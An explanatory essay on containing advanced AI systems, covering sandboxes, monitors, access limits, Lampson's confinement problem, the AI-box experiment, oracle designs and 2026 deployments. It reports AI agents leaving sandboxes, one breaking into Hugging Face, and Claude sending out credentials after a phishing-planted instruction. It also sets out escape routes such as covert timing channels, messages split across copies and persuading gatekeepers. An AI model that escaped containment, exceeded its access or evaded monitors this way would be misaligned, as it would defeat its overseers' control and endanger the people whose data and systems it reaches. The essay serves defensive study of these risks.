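# Containing advanced AI systems and what the proposals assume about the adversary

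## What does it mean to contain an AI system, and what is an adversary model?

Containment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means limiting what the system can affect or reach, whatever its aims are. Developers do this by running the system in a restricted computing environment, monitoring what it does, and limiting which files, networks and people it can access. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers have had to run programs they did not trust since the days of shared mainframes. It matters more now that companies let AI systems edit files, run commands and send data over the internet. A containment plan also depends on assumptions about the system. It may assume a single system that schemes against its developers, many copies of a system, or a tool that sometimes malfunctions. A recurring question is what must be true of the system for a given containment plan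 to work.

In computer security, and in most technical work on AI, "containment" means limits on a particular system. The word also refers to the American policy of checking Soviet expansion during the Cold War, which the diplomat George Kennan set out in the 1940s, and some recent writing on AI uses it for limits on the spread of a technology across companies and countries.

### A coding agent and its sandbox

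Suppose a company's billing program rounds some invoices wrongly, and an employee asks a coding agent to fix it. A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps on its own. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one such agent, Claude Code, which writes and tests code, edits files and runs commands. The agent opens the billing program, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the result and tries again. To do this, it needs some access to the employee's computer, but not to the payroll records stored on the same machine.

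A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that exposes only chosen files, tools and network connections. Anthropic lets its coding agent read or change only certain directories and connect only to approved servers. Each limit depends on the other, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any login keys it found, and an agent with unrestricted file access could undo the network limit.

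*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through the sandbox. Some designs place only the agent's tools inside, while others place the whole agent inside. If the billing agent can also post to the company's chat, and the chat tool runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox does not restrict what the agent posts.

Monitoring is the inspection of a system's actions, outputs or reasoning to detect and stop unwanted behaviour. For example, a second program might read each command that the billing agent runs and raise an alarm when one touches payroll. How much harm this prevents depends heavily on how soon the alarm comes. OpenAI has reported monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with a reasoning model, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the delay before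 review as 30 minutes. That is quick for an investigation, but an agent can run a great many commands in that time. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem. Ordinary logging recorded what agents did without stopping them, and operators seldom blocked an action beforehand because blocking slows the agent down.

Access restriction limits what a system may reach and which people may use it or obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The company might give the billing agent a login that opens the billing code but not the customer database, and it might let only certain employees start the agent. Readers of a plan can easily lose track of whether a restriction applies to the agent or to people.

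### How containment differs from alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. An aligned coding agent asked to fix a failing invoice test corrects the rounding error rather than deleting the test, because the company wants correct invoices. Containment limits the harm a system can do without changing its aims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for very capable systems, uses both. Training should first produce a model that does not pursue misaligned goals, and monitoring and access control should limit the harm if training fails.

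Containment and good intentions cannot replace each other. A well-meaning agent may still delete the wrong directory, and a sandbox limits the damage. But even a tight sandbox cannot protect the company from a bad fix that the agent hands over, because an employee will take the fix out and install it on the server that bills customers. Useful work has to leave the container, so somebody has to judge it when it does.

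### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, described the same difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). In his setting, a customer with confidential data wants to use a program, the service, that belongs to somebody else. Engineers already knew how to stop the service from reading files it wasn't authorized to read. But the service could still harm the customer by doing its job badly, or by passing the data it legitimately received to the service's owner. Unlike bad work, which produces wrong outputs, a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the task of constraining the service so that it cannot leak.

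Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data. The service could remember the data until its owner next calls it, or write the data to a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, it could encode information in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program could pick up a signal by watching the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, because nobody built it to carry information.

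The obvious remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson thought this sufficient but quite impractical, since even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. He replaced it with a weaker rule that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. The customer has to trust the core of the operating system, which must therefore guard every channel it offers. The customer decides in advance what the service may put into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system enforces this. Where enforcement would take too many resources, Lampson's fallback was to cap how much information a channel can carry and accept a small leak.

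Like the bill, the coding agent's fix is an output that must be released and can carry more than it should. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not part of the program itself. The same AI model can therefore run under tight limits in one office and none in the next, so it makes little sense to call a model "contained" without saying where it is running.

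Lampson's 1973 problem was simpler in one respect. He wanted to confine any program, but he did not have to consider the program's own motives, because it was the program's owner who wanted the data. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) applied the idea to AI. It still treated the system as a special case of untrusted code, but one whose developers might not know its motives and abilities.

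### The five parts of an adversary model

A system can be robust against accidents without being secure. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* distinguishes user mistakes and chance hardware failures from an adversary's deliberate attempts to break in. An adversary model states who or what a defence must withstand. In the stock example, from van Oorschot's *Computer Security and the Internet* (2021), a lone gunman on foot calls for different defences than a battalion of tanks with air support. According to Beznosov's lecture slides, *Adversary Models* (2012), attacks and countermeasures are meaningless without such a model.

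Textbooks divide the adversary model in slightly different ways. Van Oorschot lists objectives, methods, capabilities, funding, and whether the attacker starts as an insider or an outsider. For AI systems, it is convenient to divide the model into number, aims, abilities, knowledge and access. Van Oorschot includes personnel under capabilities, but number deserves its own heading here because, with enough computing power, starting a thousand copies of an AI system is almost as easy as starting one.

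We can see what each part does by starting with the mildest version of the billing agent and changing one part at a time. This version is a single agent of ordinary skill whose only goal is to fix the rounding. It knows only the project's files and can change only those files. A sandbox and a backup copy are enough to contain it.

The safeguards a company needs depend partly on what it assumes about the agent's aims. Suppose a reviewer checks one change in ten, picked at random. If the agent is merely careless and makes 22 faulty changes, the chance that the reviewer misses all of them is 0.9 to the power of 22, or just under 10%, so the reviewer will probably discover the carelessness soon. If the agent intends a single harmful change, the reviewer misses it nine times out of ten. Random checks at this rate are close to useless against such an agent, so the company would have to review every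 change that could do serious damage.

A system without hostile aims may still push against its limits. Anthropic reports that its Claude models have "helpfully" left a sandbox to complete a task. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Scientific American described the agent as pursuing the cybersecurity test it was working on far beyond what the researchers intended, and one expert it quoted denied that the agent had run amok. For a sandbox designer, the right question seems to be whether the system will push against a limit that stands between it and its goal, not whether it is malicious.

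The number of agents also matters. Suppose the sandbox lets each agent send one megabyte a day to an approved server, which is too little to steal the customer database. A thousand agents under the same rule can send a gigabyte a day, so the company has to cap the total. It also has to check what the agents share, because a common folder lets one agent leave notes for another. Babcock and colleagues therefore require a container to stop experiments running side by side from opening channels to each other.

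A more capable agent may be able to escape the sandbox by exploiting a flaw in its software. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that researchers were still finding new flaws in the leading sandboxing and virtual-machine products of their day. One layer is enough if the agent cannot find such a flaw, but otherwise the company needs several layers that do not share the same weakness, or a separate machine with nothing valuable on it.

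People tend to leave the agent's knowledge out of an adversary model. A payroll server with no password may have been safe only because nobody outside the payroll office knew its address. That protection ends once the agent reads a project document that mentions the address, and the server then needs a password. The agent's access can also change. The company may decide to save time by letting the agent install its own fixes on the live billing server. The sandbox around the agent's workspace is as strong as before, but it no longer limits the damage the agent can do. The company now needs a check before each release and a quick way to restore the previous version.

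### The model, the misuser and the thief

Plans for containing AI often mix three adversaries: the model itself, a person who misuses it, and a thief who wants its weights. Shah and colleagues separate the first two by who has bad intent, calling it misalignment when the AI does and misuse when the user does. They treat mistakes as a separate category of harm that involves no adversary and that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can largely handle.

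Misuse and misalignment are easy to confuse because the defenses against them share a vocabulary. Shah and colleagues propose countering misuse with monitoring that detects people seeking dangerous capabilities and access restrictions that admit only vetted users. They also propose monitoring and access control against a misaligned model, but there they treat the model itself as an untrusted insider. Even an excellent record of catching customers who ask for malicious code would be no evidence about what the billing agent does unasked. Alignment does not prevent misuse either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that AI that faithfully serves its users' goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

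The person misusing an AI system also doesn't have to be its user. InfoQ (2026) reported an exercise at Anthropic in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible-looking instruction to fetch cloud login credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee was honest, and Claude followed the instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. The article concludes that limits on file access and outgoing connections have to hold however legitimate a request looks, and whether it comes from a user, a model's mistake or malicious text in a tool's output.

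A thief who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the original sandbox and monitors. Defending against theft therefore means securing the weights themselves. Shah and colleagues, for example, propose limiting how many people can access them on their own authority. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that such a release is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

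Van Oorschot recommends writing down which adversaries a defence does not cover, which gives readers a specific claim to dispute. Anthropic has done this for its internal access controls. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the company claims protection against non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders or nation-state attackers. Adversaries can also work together. Shah and colleagues mention that a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help copy its weights out.

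### Which "system"?

The "system" to be contained can mean several things. It can mean the weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as parameters for the strength of the connections in a neural network. The weights are a file, and by themselves they do nothing. It can mean an instance, which is one running copy of the model with its own context and task, such as the copy working on the company's invoices. It can mean an AI agent, which is an instance running in a loop with tools. Or it can mean a swarm, which is many agents that run at once and exchange information or divide the work. The company would have a swarm if it put fifty agents on different parts of the billing program and let them leave notes for one another.

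An order to "shut the system down" means something different in each case. Closing the employee's session ends one instance but doesn't affect the weights or any other instance. Removing the agent's tools leaves a model that can only produce text. Deleting the weights prevents new instances from starting, unless someone else has a copy. Stopping one agent in a swarm leaves the other forty-nine running and able to use any notes it left for them.

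## What kind of system did the early containment proposals have in mind?

People writing about AI containment in the early 2000s, before there were swarms of coding agents to consider, mostly pictured a single machine mind, smarter than any person, that sat in sealed hardware and wanted to get out. Their proposals and much of their pessimism follow fairly directly from that picture.

### The AI-box experiment

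Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, kept meeting people who thought that sealed hardware with one channel to the programmers would keep a dangerous AI harmless. He believed that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any human, would persuade its keepers to let it out. In 2002 he offered sceptics a bet. He would play the AI, a sceptic would play the gatekeeper, and the two would talk in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused to release him, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

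Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped playing.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The AI player may not offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the releasing words by accident does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. If the AI promises a cancer cure and the gatekeeper wants to test it, the AI player decides the result. A single gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and may not consult friends. Neither player may reveal what happened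 in the conversation unless both agree.

The secrecy makes the games hard to learn from. Yudkowsky wanted it because readers of a transcript would say that they would have acted differently. That is a fair worry, but the secrecy also stops anyone from checking what persuaded the gatekeepers. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games could not establish a success rate even with randomly chosen players, since the usual 95% interval for three successes in five attempts runs from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky also chose his opponents. His policy at first was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine giving in, but the last three seemed to him merely curious.

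Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and thought persuasion was much easier than most people assume. Another report is titled *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. These reports also leave out the conversation.

Still, the games are evidence against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to say no cannot be talked out of it, since a human player persuaded two people who believed this. How far the result carries over to a real AI is unclear. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, but a real gatekeeper would also have more reason to refuse, because giving in might release something catastrophic rather than lose them a few dollars. The rules also exclude most of the precautions a real laboratory could take, such as requiring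 several people to agree, testing the AI's claims independently, or ending the conversation after five minutes. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a possible variant, but he tested only one AI player against one gatekeeper who could release the AI without anyone else's agreement.

### A virtual world that nothing leaks from

A gatekeeper who never talks to the AI should be harder to persuade. The philosopher David Chalmers explored this possibility as the "leakproof singularity". The singularity is a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, describes a fairly hopeful version. Chalmers expected greater-than-human intelligence to come from simulated evolution, and he wanted it to happen inside a virtual world that people create and monitor. One of his rules was "no red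 pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people leave their simulation.

In 2010 Chalmers published a gloomier analysis. He argued that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because people gain nothing from a system unless they observe it, and observing it lets information out. An AI that knows something about its observers can then choose behaviour that will make them let it out. So the builders also have to stop information from leaking in. They must not talk to the AI or give it human texts, and they should remove quirks that might reveal that the virtual world was designed. Even then, Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He was more optimistic about earlier and weaker systems, which people might be able to study for a while before giving them any control over the outside world.

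Chalmers assumed that the systems would have goals, desires and preferences, though he conceded that this might be a kind of anthropomorphism. He was less consistent about how many systems there would be. Evolution needs a population, so his virtual world would hold many systems at once, some of them building others. But when he discussed escape, he considered a single superintelligence working out the psychology of its observers. A population might also include systems that compete or disagree about leaving.

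### Output of a few bits

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011) tried to turn Chalmers's ideal into an engineering problem. He applied Lampson's confinement problem to an AI, which must not exchange any information with the outside unless the people in charge have authorised it. Yampolskiy later pointed out in *The AI containment problem* that an AI in control of its processor's cooling fan could use it as a covert channel to send Morse code. The adversary in the 2011 paper is a superintelligence, and he wanted his protocol to hold even if the AI had read the full description of it.

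His main idea was to let the AI choose only from answers that people had written. Ten questions with four possible answers each allow 4^10 = 2^20 = 1,048,576 distinct replies, so the whole reply carries 20 bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. That is less than the 24 bits a computer normally uses to store the word "yes".

Twenty bits are too few for a threat, a bribe, a moving speech or a useful piece of malicious code. The AI also cannot present the gatekeeper with an idea of its own. If the AI can escape only by persuading someone, as in Yudkowsky's game, this limit prevents its escape, provided that the answers really are its only output.

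That condition is easy to break. If the AI can choose among 1,024 distinguishable delays before each answer, each delay carries ten more bits, and the ten answers carry 120 bits in total. The operators can prevent this by releasing all the answers at a set time, but only if they anticipate the problem.

The limit also applies to a single reply, so an AI could send a longer message across many replies. A ten-kilobyte program contains 81,920 bits, or 4,096 replies of 20 bits each. An AI that answers one question a day would need more than eleven years to send it. Yampolskiy had a single sealed superintelligence in mind, but a thousand copies could send the program in five days if each copy sent a different piece and somebody outside put the pieces together.

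Even a short answer can do a lot of damage. If an AI picks one of four doses of a drug and three of them would kill the patient, two bits are enough to kill. Yampolskiy dealt with this by restricting people to "safe questions", which they could answer without the AI and whose possible answers look equally likely beforehand. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer, each taking three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. An honest answer saves a year and a half on average compared with tossing a coin, while a dishonest one delays the cure by three years but doesn't prevent people from getting it.

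This is a neat construction, but the scientist is safe mainly because she was going to test both cures anyway, and only partly because the output is small. The rule would also be harder to keep if the oracle were good. Once the AI had picked the right cure several times in a row, its owners would have strong reason to skip the tests or to ask for a cure that nobody had thought of, and describing a new cure takes far more than one bit.

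### Oracles that only answer questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined a less constrained design, an oracle AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, though its answers may be long. They assumed a superintelligence with possibly flawed goals, and found that even such a limited system would be hard to control. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists dangers including traps, manipulation and people coming to depend on the oracle. It also calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". This seems right if people treat the two with equal caution, because a general AI can give every answer that an oracle can and also take other actions. The claim may fail in practice if the word "oracle" makes people more trusting.

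A few years later, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the oracle's reason to manipulate anyone. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random event sometimes hides the answer from everybody. The operators then wait until the truth becomes known by other means, compare it with the hidden answer and reward the oracle for accuracy. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets no reward that depends on it. An oracle that only maximizes its reward should therefore answer as though nobody will read what it writes, so it should have no reason to manipulate readers. Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information the answer can carry, much as Yampolskiy's proposal did.

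The counterfactual oracle is clever, but it depends on the AI wanting only the reward for the present question. An AI that cared about later rewards, or about something outside the game, could still use the answers that people read to pursue those goals. The design is therefore partly an alignment method, because it contains the system only if its developers have already got part of its motivation right.

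### Bostrom's capability control

Nick Bostrom, who worked on the 2012 oracle paper, placed these ideas in a wider scheme in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He separated capability control, which limits what a superintelligence can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. This is close to the division between containment and alignment. He listed four kinds of capability control. Boxing restricts the channels between the AI and the world. Stunting limits the AI's intelligence or the information it receives. Tripwires test the system and shut it down at signs of danger. Incentive methods put the AI in surroundings where cooperating serves its goals.

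The four methods depend on different assumptions. Stunting works only if somebody can tell how much ability is too much. A tripwire fails if the AI can find it and switch it off. One incentive method relies on a population of AIs of similar strength to punish any system that breaks the rules. That method would not help against Bostrom's central worry, a single system that outgrows all its rivals.

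Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its keepers once it is strong enough to win. If that can happen, years of good behaviour inside a box are poor evidence of how the system would behave outside it. He therefore regarded capability control as a temporary aid while people work on the system's motivation.

### Is containment impossible to compute?

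*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) goes further and argues from the theory of computation that containment is impossible in principle. The argument, which appeared in a journal in 2021, starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine this correctly for every program and input.

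1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker, Harm(R, D). It always finishes, and it always reports correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and afterwards does something harmful.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to its second step and harms people. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. (T itself only calculates, so running it hurts nobody.)
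4. The checker therefore reports that HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops.
5. Anyone with the checker could now solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nobody can, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues treat deciding whether a program will do harm as part of containing it. They also assume that the program is complex and deals with people in complex ways, following Bostrom's idea of superintelligence. On these assumptions, they conclude that no computation can solve the containment problem.

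The proof about harm is correct, but it has little to do with what a container needs to do. Consider a program that searches for an odd perfect number (a number is perfect if its smaller divisors add up to it, as 1 + 2 + 3 = 6) and launches a missile when it finds one. Mathematicians have searched for centuries without learning whether such a number exists, so nobody can say whether the program is harmful. A guard can contain it without answering that question, either by refusing to run it or by running it on a computer that has no connection to any missiles.

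The first option works because the theorem concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that the halting theorem does not rule out an algorithm that answers for some inputs. A container can use a checker that answers "safe", "harmful" or "cannot tell", and refuse any program not marked "safe". Many compilers, which translate source code for a machine, similarly reject some code that would have run without error. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which describes powerful AI as uncontainable, says that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

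A sandbox takes the second option. HaltHarm is dangerous because somebody gave it a harmful step that it could execute. Without that step, it is harmless whether or not T stops, so nobody has to predict whether T will stop. A sandbox helps less with an AI that advises people, since the AI's answers may themselves be the harmful step.

Refusing whatever one cannot verify means losing some useful work, and how much depends on how much one can verify. Little is lost with a short program that adds up invoices. But the behaviour of a large neural network depends on billions of weights that nobody can read as instructions, so a strict checker would refuse nearly everything. The AI would be very safe, but the company would get almost no work from it. I would call this a serious practical problem rather than an impossibility, and it does not depend on Turing's theorem.

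### The case for the box

*Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents containment as simpler and more intuitive than alignment, on the grounds that an AI can do harm only by influencing the outside world. If its computer has no outside connection and its output passes through channels that people control, intelligence alone does not give it a way out.

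The people who build the box choose the hardware, decide who talks to the AI and for how long, and can switch it off without giving a reason. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers could only refuse to let the AI out. Builders can also add several levels of defence. Turchin (2021) modelled this kind of confinement on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants and argued that it could stop some treacherous AIs as an additional measure. A box that holds only some dangerous systems is still worth having if it costs little.

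The weak point of boxing is that the builders want something from the AI. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, which favours boxing, warns that adding information channels is one of the things that most weakens a box's safeguards. But each new channel also makes the AI more useful, so the people who set the rules always have a reason to loosen them.

Yampolskiy defended planning for the hardest case, an AI that keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he reasoned that whoever solves that case can handle the simpler ones. If resources are not a constraint, a solution for that case also works for less capable systems, but it does not obviously work for many systems at once, as the example of the thousand copies with 20 bits each shows.

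### Unknown motives, one container

A 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues asks how researchers could safely test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability at most mental tasks, before using it. They thought that existing proposals were too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. They did not assume that the AGI would be hostile. In their example, an AGI whose only goal is a high score learns to play *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. The AGI might use one to set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits. It might then discover that the surrounding software can store a larger number and break into that too, which would leave it running code on a real server.

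Researchers would test a system to learn whether it behaves like this, but the test itself may give it the chance to do so. A container therefore has to protect the test results as well as the outside world. Babcock and colleagues wanted four features that disconnecting the computer from the internet does not provide: logs that the AGI cannot alter, tripwires that it can neither remove nor inspect in detail, runs that researchers can repeat exactly, and a reset that returns the hardware to a clean state.

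The follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), sorts containers by how much they burden researchers. Light containment, such as an ordinary software sandbox or a firewall, is convenient enough for researchers who do not expect a breakthrough. Medium containment is slightly more burdensome and might, for instance, stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is for a superintelligence and needs strong theoretical grounds for believing it will hold. One example is to let the AI answer only a few yes-or-no questions and to shuffle the answers securely before release. Babcock and colleagues expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because anyone who used it would fall behind.

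The early containment proposals left the AI's motives and abilities open. They started from the "AI drives" thesis, which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will also seek to protect itself, improve itself, copy itself and acquire resources. They suggested that even if the thesis is false, it gives a sort of upper bound on how hard containment is. For abilities, they used Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" and matched them to ways the AI might escape. An AI that is good at hacking might exploit a software flaw, and one that is good at manipulation might target the staff. The proposals made no claim about which of these abilities a given AGI would have, or how quickly it would gain them.

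The early proposals were much more definite about the AGI's surroundings. They placed it in a laboratory where only a few people dealt with it directly, so the laboratory could screen and train them. The researchers also controlled all the information it learned from, which is why Babcock and colleagues thought it feasible to hide details of the container from it. Developers of today's language models gave up that control by training the models on large parts of the public internet. The training data includes material on psychology and computer security, and quite possibly on the AI-box experiment.

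They also assumed there is one AGI to test in one container. The 2017 paper predicts that the AGI will need a cluster of connected computers, each with its own trusted enforcer, but the cluster still runs a single system. The proposals mention copies mainly as something the AGI might make after it escapes. Their rule about running experiments side by side covers other systems only as a possible source of leaks.

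The assumption that the AI is a single system affects how well the safeguards work. Babcock and colleagues wanted intrusion detection partly because a failed escape would set off an alarm, and the researchers would then shut the AI down, erasing whatever progress it had made. If many instances share what they learn, the same alarm may stop only one of them, and the others keep its progress.

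## What does each containment measure assume about the system?

Yampolskiy and the other early writers planned to seal off a single AI system. A company that runs coding agents in 2026 cannot do that, because it may run hundreds of them at once, and they have to work on its files and often need its network. Instead, it relies on sandboxing, monitoring and access restriction. Researchers have also begun to add mathematical proofs about the software that carries out an agent's actions.

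Running many instances of one model can weaken these measures. The instances may cooperate by exchanging information or dividing the work. Even without contact, they may go wrong in the same way because they share the model's flaws.

### Sandboxing

A program can open a file or send data only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and many sandboxes limit what the kernel lets the program do. On Linux, the usual tools give a program its own restricted view of the files and the network, and block whole classes of requests to the kernel. Stronger sandboxes run the agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel, so an agent that gets control of that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine.

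*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* applies the same idea to the agent's own software. The model is like an untrusted user, and its tools are like requests to the kernel. The runtime, the program that runs the agent's loop, should act as the kernel and decide what to allow. Tests of four popular runtimes that people install on their own computers found much of this separation missing. All four put trusted instructions and untrusted data into the same model context. They also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who took over that code could probably bypass the permission checks.

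Engineers build sandboxes to hold a hostile program that cannot exploit a flaw in the kernel or the virtual machine. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, call a sandbox's guarantee "empirical", meaning that it covers only the attacks people have tested. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program gain extra privileges and went undisclosed for nearly a decade. A sandbox on such a kernel could have passed all its owner's tests and still been vulnerable.

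Users get little warning when a sandbox goes wrong. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found that many show the user that a sandbox exists, but few show its "health", such as its age or any signs of a leak.

Suppose the billing company from the earlier examples runs two agents. One can read the payroll directory but has no network access, and the other has network access but cannot read payroll. Each sandbox is set up correctly. If the agents share a folder, though, payroll data can pass from the first to the second and then out of the company. So the company has to treat agents that can exchange data as a single system and work out what they can do together.

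Many agents can escape without ever communicating. If the company creates a thousand sandboxes from one template, a mistake in the template leaves the same vulnerability in all of them, and copies of one model are likely to try the same convenient shortcut.

### Monitoring

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish two ways of stopping dangerous actions. Runtime filtering checks each action before it happens and blocks bad ones. Catch-and-contain lets actions go ahead and shuts the system down once somebody or something identifies a bad one. Catch-and-contain causes less delay, but it only makes sense if the company can undo the damage. That is possible when the agent overwrites a draft that an employee can restore, but not when it emails a customer list to a stranger.

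OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that may be unauthorised. A person using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then have to review the action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI warns that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work not directly connected to security. *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring covers all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI relies mainly on alignment to prevent misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

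Monitoring works if harmful actions look different from ordinary ones and the operators can stop the agent in time. These conditions can hold for a careless agent, or for a misaligned one whose bad actions are recognisable. They are less likely to hold when the overseers cannot judge the work. An accountant can see at once that deleting the tax records is wrong, but might need a week to decide whether a new method of estimating tax is sound. Clymer and colleagues expect monitoring to get harder as AI systems do more work that people can't easily evaluate.

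The number of agents also affects the workload of the people who review alarms. If an agent runs 1,000 commands a day and the monitor wrongly flags one command in 1,000, the reviewers get one false alarm a day. With 1,000 agents, they get 1,000 a day. The company can hire more reviewers or make the monitor less sensitive, and the second option is much cheaper.

When agents cooperate, operators need to inspect the messages between them and judge the group's work as well as each session. Clymer and colleagues suggest restricting communication between agents and quarantining any that start to misbehave before the problem spreads.

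Monitoring can work unusually well against copies that share a flaw but don't communicate with each other. Operators learn something about every copy from the first alarm, and if they can stop all the copies at once, most may never reach the fault. This advantage disappears if the monitor has the same flaw. A company that uses one model to write code and check it should expect the checker to miss some of the writer's mistakes. Clymer and colleagues propose training the monitors on different data, then testing whether their mistakes are uncorrelated.

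### Limits on the model and limits on its users

For Astra, OpenAI had to limit both the model and the people who use it.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI said such a model could cause severe harm if malicious people used it, or if it took unauthorised actions when nobody had asked it to do anything harmful.

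The staged release mostly addressed malicious users. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of business customers, including members of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the launch version as limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security. OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported that the most advanced cyber features went to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to give Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders, access to them next. OpenAI had added this tier and a Red tier in August, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals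 new cyber model* described access as restricted to approved users.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and it applies a stricter standard to accounts it considers higher-risk. In the company's own tests against attempts to talk the model out of its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so controlling who can make the requests remains useful.

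Checking users does much less to prevent the model's own unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency and several national agencies among the organisations with access to its cyber models. These organisations presumably won't ask the models to attack a hospital, but an agent that strays from its assigned target can do as much damage from a NATO account as from any other, and perhaps more if the approved user has a version that refuses less. OpenAI points out that the danger of unauthorised actions by the model also exists during internal development, where the users are its own staff, as they were in the Hugging Face incident.

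A later OpenAI product combines the two kinds of limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes Daybreak Red Team, in which coordinated agents look for weaknesses in a customer's web applications. Only customers in an early-access programme can use it. The agents work in isolated environments, and a review system controls which applications and network endpoints they can reach. If either the checks on customers or the limits on the agents fail, the other still applies.

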